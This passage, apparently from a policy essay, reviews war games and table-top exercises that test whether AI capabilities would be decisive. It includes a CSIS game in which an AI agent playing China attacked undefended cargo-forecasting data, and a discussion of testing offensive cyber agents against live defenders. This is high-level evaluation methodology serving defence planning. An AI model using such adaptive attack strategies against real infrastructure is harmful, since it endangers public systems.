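Several of these exercises produced useful results about preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs in which a total of 119 participants faced a biological threat. The capabilities proposed afterwards included early-warning systems and better monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another scenario and also identifies capabilities that players wanted to have in place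 beforehand. Both papers list what officials found they lacked when the crisis came, but they don't show that having those capabilities would have changed the result.

In a third exercise, reported in Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, the players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and whether they believed the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage. Officials who agree on what an evaluation shows about a model could therefore still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about whether getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

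*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members for two turns. The exercises showed how much governments depend on AI developers for information. A cabinet can hardly judge whether a capability is decisive if it can learn what the model can do only from the company that built it.

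CSIS has run games in which the threat changes in response to the players. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which an AI agent played Beijing. By the third move the American side was defending a wide range of systems, so the agent attacked logistics software that nobody had defended. It targeted the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo instead of trying to shut the systems down. CSIS observed that each defensive choice showed the attacker the defenders' priorities.

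A fixed test could not have produced that result, because the agent chose the weak point after seeing what the Americans protected. But the game's rules determined how much damage corrupted cargo data would do. The game is therefore good evidence that an attacker would target cargo data, but weaker evidence that corrupting it would delay an army.

Testers can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by running attacks on real computers instead of having an umpire judge what works. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simpler settings are no longer hard enough for AI agents, and that assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Beating a tired team of three doesn't show that a model would beat a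 national cyber agency, so testers would need to report who was defending as carefully as they report the model's budget.

To judge decisiveness, organisers could play the same scenario with and without the capability and compare the results. A reliable comparison takes more games than most organisers run. If one side won nine of ten games with the capability and five of ten without it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. If it won 36 of 40 with the capability and 20 of 40 without it, chance would do so less than once in 1,000 times. AI agents could play dozens of games cheaply, but the results would show how AI agents fight, and human commanders might behave quite differently.

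The organisers could also vary, from game to game, whether the defenders learn of the capability on the first turn, three turns later, or only when the attacker uses it. If early warning restored the defenders' chances, the capability would be decisive only as a surprise, and detecting it in testing would be very valuable. If the defenders lost even with early warning, more testing of the model would not save them, and they would need a different force or an agreement with the rival.

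Working backwards and running games can each correct some of the other's omissions. Analysts who work backwards have to think of the effect, and they can easily overlook a countermeasure. In a game, the players supply the countermeasures, but the organisers have to think of the capability and write rules for it. The submarine table, for instance, could supply the rules for a game, and if a player found a cheap way to blind the sensors, analysts could add that countermeasure to the table.
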